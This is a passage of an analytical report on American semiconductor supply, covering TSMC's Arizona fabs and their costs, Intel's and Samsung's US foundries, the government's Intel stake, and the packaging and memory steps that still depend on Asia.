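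TSMC's second Arizona fab will probably add little to the supply of finished chips before 2028. "Volume production" means only the beginning of a fab's useful output, and 3DTested expects only limited volumes of 3 nm chips from Arizona in 2027. A wafer started in September of that year may not come out until December or January, and its chips still need packaging and testing.

The time between the arrival of the first machines and volume production seems to be falling, from about two years at the first fab to a year or less at the second. Construction is not getting faster. The first fab took 20 months from the start of work to the arrival of machines. The second took about four years, although much of that delay was TSMC's choice, and Chen's date for the third implies 29 months. In 2025 the company was aiming to build Arizona fabs in two years, according to New Electronics' *TSMC looks to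 compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*.

### Early delays

The first fab was delayed mainly by a shortage of skilled labour. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan, which angered Arizona's construction unions, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. In January 2024 TSMC postponed the second fab, partly because of uncertainty over subsidies.

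Wei said in January 2025 that permits had made construction take at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that some chemicals cost several times as much.

The labour shortage has eased enough for TSMC to run one fab and equip another. The company employed more than 3,500 people in Arizona in July 2026, but it expects to need 6,000 for the first three fabs and 18,000 for the full plan. The City of Phoenix lists several training schemes meant to supply these workers.

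Permits still sometimes determine how soon TSMC can build. TSMC started building the third fab within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, which suggests the company was ready and waiting. The fourth fab moved faster, going from a pending permit application in mid-January 2026 to early construction by late April.

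More suppliers have come to Arizona, though the cluster of firms around TSMC's Taiwanese fabs took decades to form. The gas companies Linde and Air Liquide now supply the site, according to *TSMC Arizona*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the project. The City of Phoenix counts more than 70 semiconductor expansions in the state since 2020, worth over $314 billion. That total presumably includes TSMC's whole pledge, in which case all the other companies together account for about $49 billion.

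TSMC told investors in October 2026 that chipmaking machines were in short supply, a newer problem that affects every fab in the world. It said it was working with the machines' makers well in advance. Its Arizona factories now compete for those machines with 13 new plants in Taiwan.

### Output, yield and customers

TSMC does not publish the output of its first Arizona fab. It says on its website only that the whole campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an online database entry, gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the first fab and a target of 50,000 for the second, of which 30,000 would be N3. These numbers are unconfirmed. If they are roughly right, the first fab is at best about the size of an average advanced logic fab, and the second fab's N3 output would be less than a fifth of TSMC's worldwide target of 165,000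 wafers a month.

Apple announced in October 2026 that the Arizona fab was producing more than 100 million chips that year for Apple products, including iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). This is less output than the number suggests, because one device can contain several chips and a watch chip is much smaller than a phone processor. Apple did not name the chips or give their share of its total supply.

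A wafer might yield about 600 working phone processors. If all 100 million of Apple's chips were that size, Apple would need about 167,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. Smaller chips would require fewer wafers. Apple's announcement is therefore compatible with PolicyRisk's range, and it suggests that Apple takes a large part of the fab's output. That leaves less capacity for AI processors, which are much larger, so each wafer yields far fewer of them.

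The evidence on quality is better, although it comes from TSMC, which says the first fab's yield is comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan. PolicyRisk puts the yield at 92 percent, again without confirmation. TSMC's claim is plausible because large customers keep using the fab and would notice if many of their chips failed. Comparable yields also address an early doubt about whether American workers could run TSMC's processes. But N4 was already a mature process when Arizona adopted it, so its success there is weaker evidence that N2, which uses a new kind of transistor, will succeed too.

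The first batches of chips from Arizona went to Apple, Nvidia and AMD, New Electronics reported in June 2025. AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC processors there on the 2 nm process, and later products on A14, but has announced no dates for either. It already sells sixth-generation processors made elsewhere, so Arizona would be a second source. AI processors made in Phoenix also need advanced packaging, but TSMC only began early work on its first American packaging plant in 2026.

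### Costs

The Arizona fabs are expensive mainly because all advanced fabs are. The early plans came to about $20 billion per fab. The best cost breakdown comes from TSMC's application for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion plant in Texas. About $14 billion would go on machines and $8.6 billion on buildings and other property, according to Newtalk's *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (2026). Machines cost much the same everywhere, so most of the extra cost of building in America must come from the buildings and other property.

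Operating wages are also small compared with the cost of the machines. The Texas plant would employ at least 2,099 people at an average of $133,000 a year, a payroll of about $280 million. If TSMC wrote off the machines over five years, the annual cost would be $2.8 billion, ten times the payroll. Higher American wages have a greater effect on the cost of construction, which employs thousands of people for years before the fab earns anything, and on the prices that local suppliers charge.

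TSMC's overseas fabs lower its gross margin, an effect the company calls "dilution" and reports in percentage points. In October 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, put dilution at nearly two points for 2026 and expected three to four points in the next few years, as more American fabs start up. TSMC's revenue should reach about $176 billion in 2026, so two points is roughly $3.5 billion. The figure covers fabs in other countries as well as Arizona, and part of it reflects the normal cost of starting a new fab before it is full.

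TSMC can easily afford the start-up costs in Arizona. Its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even though those costs reduced it. The new 2 nm lines in Taiwan also lowered the margin, so expensive start-ups are not unique to Arizona.

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million (just over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Investors expected a recovery to depend on the second fab. Chen reported that by July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits again.

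Customers pay part of the extra cost. New Electronics reported that in 2025 some analysts expected TSMC to raise prices at its American fabs by more than 10 percent. Mickle's industry sources put the premium for American-made chips at over 25 percent. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is a price rise and the second is a comparison with Taiwan. TSMC does not publish its prices, but Wei said in October 2026 that they vary with the place of production and the technology (三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*).

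Buyers once refused to pay such a premium for safety. They are more willing now because advanced chips are scarce, so an Arizona wafer often adds to their supply instead of replacing a cheaper Taiwanese one. They might become less willing if demand for AI chips falls, in which case TSMC remains free to slow its later fabs.

### TSMC's forecast for Arizona's share

TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips once the fabs it has announced there are finished. It first gave this figure in April 2025, when it planned six fabs, and the City of Phoenix repeated it in July 2026, after the plan had grown. TSMC has not said when it expects to reach that share. Construction under the six-fab plan alone would continue beyond 2030, according to the Phoenix Business Journal, so Arizona would not reach 30 percent until the 2030s.

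At the end of 2026 Arizona has none of TSMC's N2 capacity, because the only working fab there makes N4 chips. The gap with Taiwan will widen in 2027, when TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double, because all of that growth will be in Taiwan.

Arizona's share will also fall below 30 percent if TSMC adds fabs in Taiwan faster than it now plans, even if every American fab opens on time. For a buyer worried about losing supply from Taiwan, the number of wafers from Arizona matters more than the percentage, and TSMC has not forecast that number.

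### A possible plant in Texas

TSMC is also considering a second American site. On 23 November 2026 its Arizona subsidiary applied for tax relief on a fab in Brazos County, Texas, that would make chips of 2 nm or below. The site is more than 3,200 acres and has room for several fabs, but the application covers only one. Construction would start in 2027 and production in 2031. Most of the spending on machines would come in 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

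The Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, has recommended TSMC's application for a state incentive, and the College Station school district will hold a public hearing on 10 December (KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026)). The district and the governor must both agree to the deal, which would save TSMC an estimated $354 million in school taxes, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). TSMC has not decided to build there, and in its application it names more land in Arizona as the alternative.

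The local tax relief is worth less than 2 percent of the plant's cost. The federal credit could be worth up to $7.9 billion, but a plant that starts construction in 2027 would miss the credit's deadline unless Congress extends it.

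## Intel and Samsung as alternative makers in the United States

Outside China, only TSMC, Intel and Samsung make leading-edge logic chips in volume. Intel has produced chips on its newest process, 18A, in Arizona since late 2025. Samsung plans to start up a 2 nm fab in Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2026. Both have had more trouble finding customers than building fabs.

### What a second company adds

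TSMC's Arizona fabs protect chip buyers against the loss of the company's fabs in Taiwan, but not against problems at TSMC itself. The company develops its processes in Taiwan, where most of its engineers work. If a war cut the Arizona fabs off from those engineers, the fabs could probably keep using their existing processes but would struggle to adopt new ones. A serious fault in a new TSMC process would affect fabs in both places. TSMC alone also decides how fast to build in Arizona and what to charge, so a customer with no other supplier has little influence over either.

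Intel develops its processes in Oregon and could keep improving them without Taiwan. Samsung offers less protection, because its laboratories and most of its fabs are in South Korea, whose ports and trade would suffer badly in a war over Taiwan.

TSMC's American fabs have a large advantage over Intel's and Samsung's. A customer whose chip TSMC already makes on N4 in Taiwan can order the same chip from Arizona after testing samples, but would have to redesign part of it to move to Intel or Samsung. If supply from Taiwan were suddenly cut off, Intel and Samsung would therefore mainly help customers that had already done the redesign.

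### Moving a design to another foundry

Moving a chip design from one foundry to another is called design porting. A design has a logical part, which specifies what the circuits do, and a physical part, the layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Most of the logic can stay the same, but the layout has to change because each foundry has its own transistors, spacing rules and library of small standard circuits.

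To move a chip to a new foundry, designers start with the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that describes what the process can make. They lay out the chip again, then check that signals arrive on time and that the chip won't overheat. They also need new versions of any blocks they license from other firms, such as memory connections, and the owners may not offer them for a less popular foundry. Intel's 18A requires more changes than most processes because it delivers power through wires on the back of the wafer, while TSMC's N3 and N2 deliver it from the front.

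The designers then send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. As Nam (2026) explains in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, the foundry makes a new set of patterned plates for its lithography machines and uses them to produce samples, which the customer must qualify before mass production. Each round of samples takes three to five months. If the first round reveals a fault, the samples alone can take most of a year.

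TSMC and Samsung are both due to make Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first gave the chip to TSMC alone and added Samsung in October 2025, before the design was finished. He said in April 2026 that the two would make slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently". Samsung spent the following months fitting the design to its own process, and one of its engineers announced in July that its version had reached tape-out. A company that had designed a chip only for TSMC would probably need longer to add a second foundry.

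There is no reliable public figure for the usual cost of porting a chip design to another foundry. The Commerce Department paid one CHIPS Act recipient $32.1 million to support design porting, according to GAO, so the cost can run to tens of millions of dollars. A company like Apple could easily afford that, since designing a new flagship phone processor can cost $1 billion or more. The engineers' time may matter more than the money, because a team that ports an existing chip isn't working on the next one. Splitting an order also gives each foundry fewer wafers from which to learn how to raise the yield.

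### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's subsidies into shares. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion CHIPS Act award. The government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In return it got 9.9 percent of the company, a stake then worth $8.9 billion. The government had already promised Intel both sums before the deal.

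The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants for another 5 percent of the company, which it can exercise only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its fabs. Some of the government's shares are still in escrow, and the Commerce Department receives them as Intel carries out the Secure Enclave work, according to the company's second-quarter results (Intel (2026)).

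The deal also changed what Intel had to do for the grant. The original award covered six projects. The amended award removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached and counted the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion, the amount of the grant, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce immediately considered all six complete, including Intel's Ohio site, which accounts for $1.5 billion of the funding and is years away from making a chip. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

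GAO valued the stake at about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, five times its value at the time of the deal. The paper gain of almost $36 billion was larger than all the factory grants Commerce had awarded by then combined. But the stake's value can change quickly. Intel's shares fell by around 16 percent in after-hours trading on 29 October after a disappointing profit forecast (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*).

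The gain in Intel's share price is a poor measure of what the company has built. Intel spent $7.6 billion on plant and equipment worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from $10.7 billion a year earlier. Investors were probably responding mainly to demand for Intel's own server processors, since second-quarter sales in its data centre division rose 59 percent from a year earlier.

Intel's share price can still help pay for fabs. By October 2026 the company had raised $23 billion by selling new shares (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*), more than twice what the government had agreed to pay. Intel might have found it much harder to raise that sum in the summer of 2025, when it was losing money and cutting its workforce. It's impossible to say how much of the recovery was due to government support and how much to the AI boom.

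### Intel's processes and plants

Intel's 18A process competes with TSMC's N2. Intel uses it at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, to make parts for its Core Ultra Series 3 personal computer processors. In the second quarter of 2026 it launched Xeon 6+, its first server processor on 18A. Intel is therefore already mass-producing chips of this generation in the United States, which TSMC doesn't plan to do in Arizona for several years.

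The quality and cost of the process are harder to judge. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that the yield had reached 70 percent, but did not say how he measured it (Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). This matters because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so the same process gives different yields for different products. Intel has cut the cost of making chips on 18A by 40 percent, but its foundry division still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

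An improved version, 18A-P, entered risk production in June 2026, the stage at which a chipmaker produces small batches to prove that a process works. Designs for 18A also work on 18A-P, so a customer can start with 18A and move to 18A-P.

In October 2026 Intel released version 0.9 of the design kit for 14A, its next-generation process. This version is close to the final one that customers need for detailed design. Intel had warned in July 2025 that it might stop developing 14A if it could not find a significant outside customer. A year later it still listed finding such customers as a risk in its results, and Blackwood notes that it did not identify a new high-volume customer in its October results. If Intel gave up 14A, the United States would lose its main home-grown successor to 18A.

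Intel has scaled back its other plans. In January 2022 it announced two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, that would cost $20 billion and begin production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 and the second's to 2032, and that July it said it would slow construction further. It also cancelled its planned fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, and a packaging plant in Poland.

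These cuts saved cash when Intel was short of it, but demand then recovered much faster than Intel expected. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, found that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. In October Tan said he was "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand for its processors (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Intel has begun spending again, including €5 billion to make more server processors on its older Intel 3 process.

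The shortage limits Intel's value as a reserve supplier. If its fabs are already full of its own processors, it can make chips for others in a crisis only by making fewer of its own. Intel also depends partly on Taiwan. Its Core Ultra Series 3 processors combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and TSMC makes some of those pieces.

### Intel's search for customers

Intel's foundry division reported revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58 percent in a year. That figure includes sales to Intel's other divisions (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). Intel subtracted $6.3 billion from its total revenue to avoid counting internal sales twice. If nearly all of that came from the foundry's internal sales, outside customers paid the foundry about $400 million, or 6 percent of its revenue. By comparison, TSMC's customers paid it an average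 of more than $30 billion a quarter in 2025.

President Trump announced on 18 June 2026 that Apple had agreed to work with Intel to design and produce chips in the United States (Mion (2026), in *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*). He gave no details, according to Snow (2026), in *Trump says Apple and Intel will build chips together in US*. Other reports have said that Apple may use Intel's 18A-P process for future Mac processors, but neither company had confirmed this by 19 November.

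Apple would be a valuable customer because it orders in huge volumes and demands high quality, so its approval would reassure other customers. But it may not have chosen Intel freely. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) relays another outlet's report that the plan followed White House pressure during negotiations over chip tariffs. This evidence is second-hand, but the president announced the agreement himself, which suggests that the government was closely involved.

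On 18 November 2026, Tan said Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or the expected revenue. It is unclear why Tan called this customer the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Intel has not explained how the two deals differ, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026).

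Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. In February 2024 Intel said Microsoft would make a chip on 18A, yet 33 months later Tan described another customer as the first. Microsoft's new agreement with Intel, also announced on 18 November, covers packaging and the supply of Intel's own processors. The unnamed customer has signed a contract, but if it has only begun its design, it still has to complete tape-out, samples and qualification, so large volumes before 2028 seem unlikely.

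### The dispute over state ownership

The main argument for the stake is security. Chip buyers had been unwilling to pay extra for a safer supply. Without enough customers, Intel might have sold or closed its foundry business, and the United States would have lost its only domestic developer of leading-edge processes. A government shareholder can discourage a sale and reassure customers that Intel will survive. Senator Bernie Sanders, who often opposes Trump, supported the idea on grounds of fairness, arguing that taxpayers who subsidise a company should share in its profits.

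Opponents of the stake argue that a government with shares in one chipmaker can't deal fairly with the others. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the stake a step towards socialism. The government sets chip tariffs, issues export licences and subsidises TSMC and Samsung, and it now also profits when Intel does better. Officials could use tariffs to push customers towards Intel even if another foundry would serve them better, and the reported pressure on Apple is the clearest example of this so far.

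Government pressure on customers might still help Intel. A foundry needs large orders to improve its yield, but buyers want to see a good yield before they order. Officials can break this deadlock by persuading one big customer to go first. However, a company that places an order to avoid a tariff may give Intel its least important chips and keep the rest at TSMC. A reward for buying American-made chips from any foundry would reduce dependence on Taiwan without favouring Intel, in which the government owns shares.

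### Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas

Samsung has made chips in Austin, Texas, since the 1990s, but on older processes. In November 2021 it announced a $17 billion fab in nearby Taylor, with production to begin in the second half of 2024. In April 2024 the Commerce Department offered it up to $6.4 billion towards a larger plan of more than $40 billion, with two leading-edge fabs, a research centre and a packaging plant. By the final award that December, Samsung had reduced its planned investment to $37 billion, and Commerce cut the grant by about a quarter, to $4.7 billion.

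By then Samsung had missed its original production date. It had built most of the first building but was slow to install machines because it lacked customers, and it changed its plan for the fab from 4 nm chips to 2 nm.

Tesla gave Samsung a reason to finish the fab. In July 2025 the two companies signed a $16.544 billion contract, running until the end of 2033, for Tesla's AI6 chip, the successor to AI5. Samsung's latest quarterly filing lists the same amount (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, or roughly a sixth of Samsung's foundry revenue in 2025. Samsung had already been entitled to a grant for seven months when it signed, so Tesla's order seems to have done more than the subsidy to get the machines installed.

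Reports disagree about when production at Samsung's Texas plant began or will begin. Farooqui's *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (2026) reported in September 2026 that it had already started. But in November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) still expected only trial operations in December and mass production in 2027. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* gave a similar timetable, with full-scale production in early 2027. The September report probably referred to early test work.

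Full-scale production in early 2027 may also be optimistic. On Samsung's October earnings call, an executive said that mass production of a new 2 nm chip for a large customer would begin in the second half of 2027 (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). He did not name the customer or the fab. If he meant Tesla and Taylor, the fab may have little to sell in its first months.

Yield is the main uncertainty. Nam mentions a market assumption that Samsung's 2 nm yield has passed 60 percent, but that figure comes from outside the company and would reflect work in South Korea. A new fab with new staff often starts with a lower yield. Liang (2026) writes in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that the timing of Tesla's AI5 deliveries and possible 2 nm orders from the chip designer Broadcom both depend on how well the Taylor fab performs.

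Taylor won't have much spare capacity even if it performs well. Samsung has already assigned all the planned capacity of the first fab, according to EconoTimes, and expects demand for its 8 nm and newer processes to exceed supply throughout 2027. Workers had largely finished the foundations of a second fab by August 2026, according to the town's mayor (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*). Samsung aims to start trial production there in 2029 and mass production in 2030.

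### How the two companies compare

| | Intel | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Newest process in the United States | 18A, in volume production since late 2025 | 2 nm, trial operations due in December 2026 |
| Where it develops processes | United States | South Korea |
| Foundry revenue | $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from Intel itself | $12.6 billion in 2025 |
| Main outside customer for its newest American process | One unnamed company, for 18A-P; volume unknown | Tesla, $16.5 billion until 2033 |
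| Next new American site or fab | Ohio, 2030 or 2031 | Second Taylor fab, 2030 |

*Status on 5 December 2026. The revenue figures cover each company's fabs worldwide.*

Intel is ahead in American production, while Samsung has much more experience making chips for other companies. Neither publishes the number of wafers its American fabs make, so their volumes are difficult to compare directly. Samsung's contract with Tesla is stronger evidence of demand than anything Intel has announced, because it has a named customer, a price and an end date.

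Intel and Samsung are still weak alternatives to TSMC for AI processors. Tesla's chips run AI software, but mostly in cars and robots, and neither company has announced a large American order for data-centre processors. Samsung is discussing 2 nm orders with AMD, and Nam mentions reports that the AI company Anthropic might have Samsung make its own chips. Either deal would do more to reduce dependence on Taiwan than another order for phone or car chips.

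Whether Intel or Samsung is the better second supplier depends on the buyer. A buyer that fears a wider war in East Asia has good reason to prefer Intel, whose laboratories and newest fab are in the United States. But AMD and other designers of server processors compete directly with Intel. They may not want to show a rival their plans, or depend on it for capacity when Intel's own processors are in short supply. Samsung also sells its own processors, mainly for phones, but it doesn't compete with these companies in servers.

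## Packaging and memory: the steps after the wafer

TSMC's Arizona fab makes chips for Nvidia's AI processors, but the company sends them to Taiwan for packaging. It has no plant outside Taiwan for CoWoS, the packaging method it uses for AI processors. The memory in the same package comes mainly from South Korea. Several companies are building American plants for these steps, but most of the plants will open in 2028 or have no opening date.

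### The route of an Arizona wafer

Nvidia's Blackwell processors are the best-documented case. TSMC was increasing its output of Blackwell wafers in Phoenix by October 2025 (Marquez, 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*). By July 2026 it had made the first Arizona chips for the GB300, a later Blackwell model. These still had to go to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*), as did every other Blackwell chip made in Arizona (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*).

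Engineers call an unpackaged chip a die. Each Blackwell processor in a GB300 system has two dies, both close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It passes through these steps:

| Step | Main companies | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor dies | TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona |
| Making and stacking the memory | SK hynix | South Korea |
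| Making the interposer, which links the dies and memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making the substrate, the small board underneath | Ibiden, Unimicron | Japan, Taiwan |
| CoWoS assembly | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Final testing | King Yuan Electronics | Taiwan |
| Building the server | Foxconn, Wistron | Houston and Dallas, Texas |

*The route of an Arizona-made Blackwell processor in 2026. Other companies also supply some of these steps.*

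The first and last steps are in the United States, and most of the work between them is in Asia. In peacetime, air freight adds almost nothing to the price of dies, because they are light and very valuable. TSMC could therefore open a fab in Arizona years before it had a packaging plant there.

Less is documented about where other chips made in Arizona are packaged. Apple's phone processors use InFO, a TSMC packaging method simpler than CoWoS. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors sit on an ordinary substrate with no interposer, so many packaging companies could assemble them outside Taiwan. Dependence on CoWoS is mainly a problem for AI processors.

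### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". An AI processor needs data from memory very quickly. Each HBM stack in a GB300 system has 1,024 data connections, so eight stacks need 8,192 within a few centimetres. The wiring in an ordinary package is too coarse to fit that many.

The interposer solves this problem with much finer wiring. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon, which TSMC makes with the same kinds of machine that a fab uses. Large sheets are fragile and hard to make, so Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into a moulded layer.

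Machines place tested dies and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers and join them with thousands of microscopic solder bumps. They fill the gaps with resin, grind down the back of the wafer to expose its vertical connections, and cut it into units. They then mount each unit on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to attach the processor to a circuit board.

### Why other companies cannot copy it quickly

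Much of the difficulty is in yield. The interposer has to be thin, and the silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp and break its connections. Problems with thin interposers left TSMC's first CoWoS product, for the chip designer Xilinx, with no working units for a time. Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, described this to Ho (2026) in *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*.

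Packages with more parts also have more chances to fail. A GB300 processor has ten dies and stacks. If a factory attaches each one successfully 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the packages will work. If it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 99 percent will work. A single bad connection can ruin a package of expensive parts, so customers have good reason to stay with a supplier that has years of practice.

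Traditional packaging companies have also lacked some of the skills they need. *Behind CoWoS (part 2)* (Ho, 2026) reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all brought techniques from their fabs into packaging. Newcomers also have to catch up with a method that keeps changing. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS packages with 24 HBM stacks in 2029, three times as many as a GB300 processor has, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

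These obstacles matter less to TSMC, which already knows how to do the work. Its progress in Arizona therefore depends mainly on buildings, machines and trained staff. The company expects its total CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold over the period.

### How much capacity there is, and where

In June 2026 TrendForce estimated that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during the year, and that partner companies would add 50,000 to 60,000. TSMC planned to expand its capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027, and TrendForce expected a severe worldwide shortage to begin easing by then.

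Earlier forecasts were too low. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* reported a newspaper's projection of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, thought in June 2025 that shortages in 2026 were fairly unlikely. Demand for AI processors has since outgrown packaging capacity, even though that capacity has expanded very fast.

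There is no official figure for Taiwan's share of this capacity, but these estimates give a minimum. On TrendForce's numbers, TSMC would have between 67 and 74 percent of the total. DIGITIMES had forecast that CoWoS itself would make up 72 percent in 2026, and similar methods the rest. All of TSMC's working CoWoS plants are in Taiwan, including sites in Tainan, Zhunan and Chiayi, so the island has at least two-thirds of the world's capacity. Its share is probably well above that, because ASE, the largest of the partner companies, does much of its advanced packaging there. Most of the remainder is in South Korea and China. These figures leave out Intel's rival method.

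TSMC would need about 1.5 CoWoS wafers to package the chips from each Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. A fab's wafer holds about 60 Blackwell dies, and if 48 of them work, they are enough for 24 processors. A CoWoS wafer has room for only about 16 processors of this size, since each also needs space for its memory. On this rough estimate, 5,000 Arizona wafers a month would require 7,500 CoWoS wafers, or about 6 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026. An American packaging plant could be small by Taiwanese standards and still package all the AI chips that Arizona is likely to make in the next few years.

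### American plants for CoWoS

TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant has been in early construction since 2026, but the company has not announced a volume for it. GeekRadar noted that TSMC did not say in its December statement on the Phoenix site which chips the plant would handle or when. According to Saleem, TSMC will be able to complete Blackwell processors and their successors in Arizona once its planned packaging plants there are running.

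Amkor, an American packaging company, will probably start sooner. TSMC said in October 2024 that it would buy packaging and testing from Amkor's planned plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, and named CoWoS and InFO as possible methods. The two companies turned this plan into a ten-year agreement in June 2026. Amkor's announcement (2026) gave no volume, price or starting date. When Amkor broke ground on the plant in October 2025, it said production would start in 2028, and a summary on an industry forum, SemiWiki's *TSMC breaks cover with a 10-year Amkor packaging deal*, gives the same year.

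The agreement lets TSMC add American packaging capacity without building and staffing all of it. It also gives Amkor a reason to invest, since a plant in Arizona would have few customers if TSMC kept sending its wafers to Taiwan for packaging. But the companies have not said how many CoWoS wafers the plant will handle, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will package most of Arizona's AI chips or only a few.

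GlobalFoundries will make interposers at its fab in Malta, New York, under a five-year, $2 billion agreement with TSMC. Volume production should begin in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. This would move another step out of Taiwan, but only for some processors, because the agreement covers interposers for CoWoS-S and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L.

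### Intel's alternative

Intel's method, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), replaces the large interposer with small pieces of silicon buried in the substrate only where two dies meet. These bridges have fine wiring, and the rest of the package uses the substrate's ordinary wiring. This saves silicon and makes very large packages easier to build, but the substrate is harder to make, and the dies have to line up precisely with the bridges.

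EMIB is an established technology that Intel has used for its own server processors and graphics chips and for programmable chips from Altera, its former subsidiary. Intel already has an advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, and also packages chips in Malaysia.

Under its November 2026 agreement with Intel, Microsoft will use EMIB for chips it designs for Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly to the method, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). The announcement did not include a contract value or quantity. Microsoft's first two AI processors, Maia 100 and Maia 200, used CoWoS-S (金融界, *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装*, 2026). The agreement is therefore evidence that a large customer sees EMIB as a substitute.

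Intel's EMIB packaging does not make Microsoft independent of Taiwan. The main dies in Maia 300, which Microsoft released in October 2026, use TSMC's N2P process, a version of N2, and TSMC makes N2 chips only in Taiwan. If Intel packaged such a processor in New Mexico, the dies would still have to be shipped from Taiwan. EMIB would do more for security if a customer used it with dies from Arizona or from Intel's own fabs. Nvidia could not quickly switch its existing processors to EMIB, because it would have to redesign and requalify the package.

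### Memory

HBM is a stack of memory dies with vertical connections through them, on top of a base die that controls the flow of data. Only SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large volumes. SK hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, and Micron has large memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan. A blockade of Taiwan alone would leave most of this supply intact, but a wider war in East Asia might not.

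TSMC has recently become more important to memory as well. SK hynix made its own base dies for earlier generations, but TSMC makes them for its HBM4, the generation after the memory used in Blackwell. Some Korean memory now depends on a part from a Taiwanese company.

SK hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in April 2024, with mass production planned for the second half of 2028. The plant would stack and package high-bandwidth memory, but SK hynix intended to keep making the memory dies in South Korea, so the plant would not create an American supply of the memory itself.

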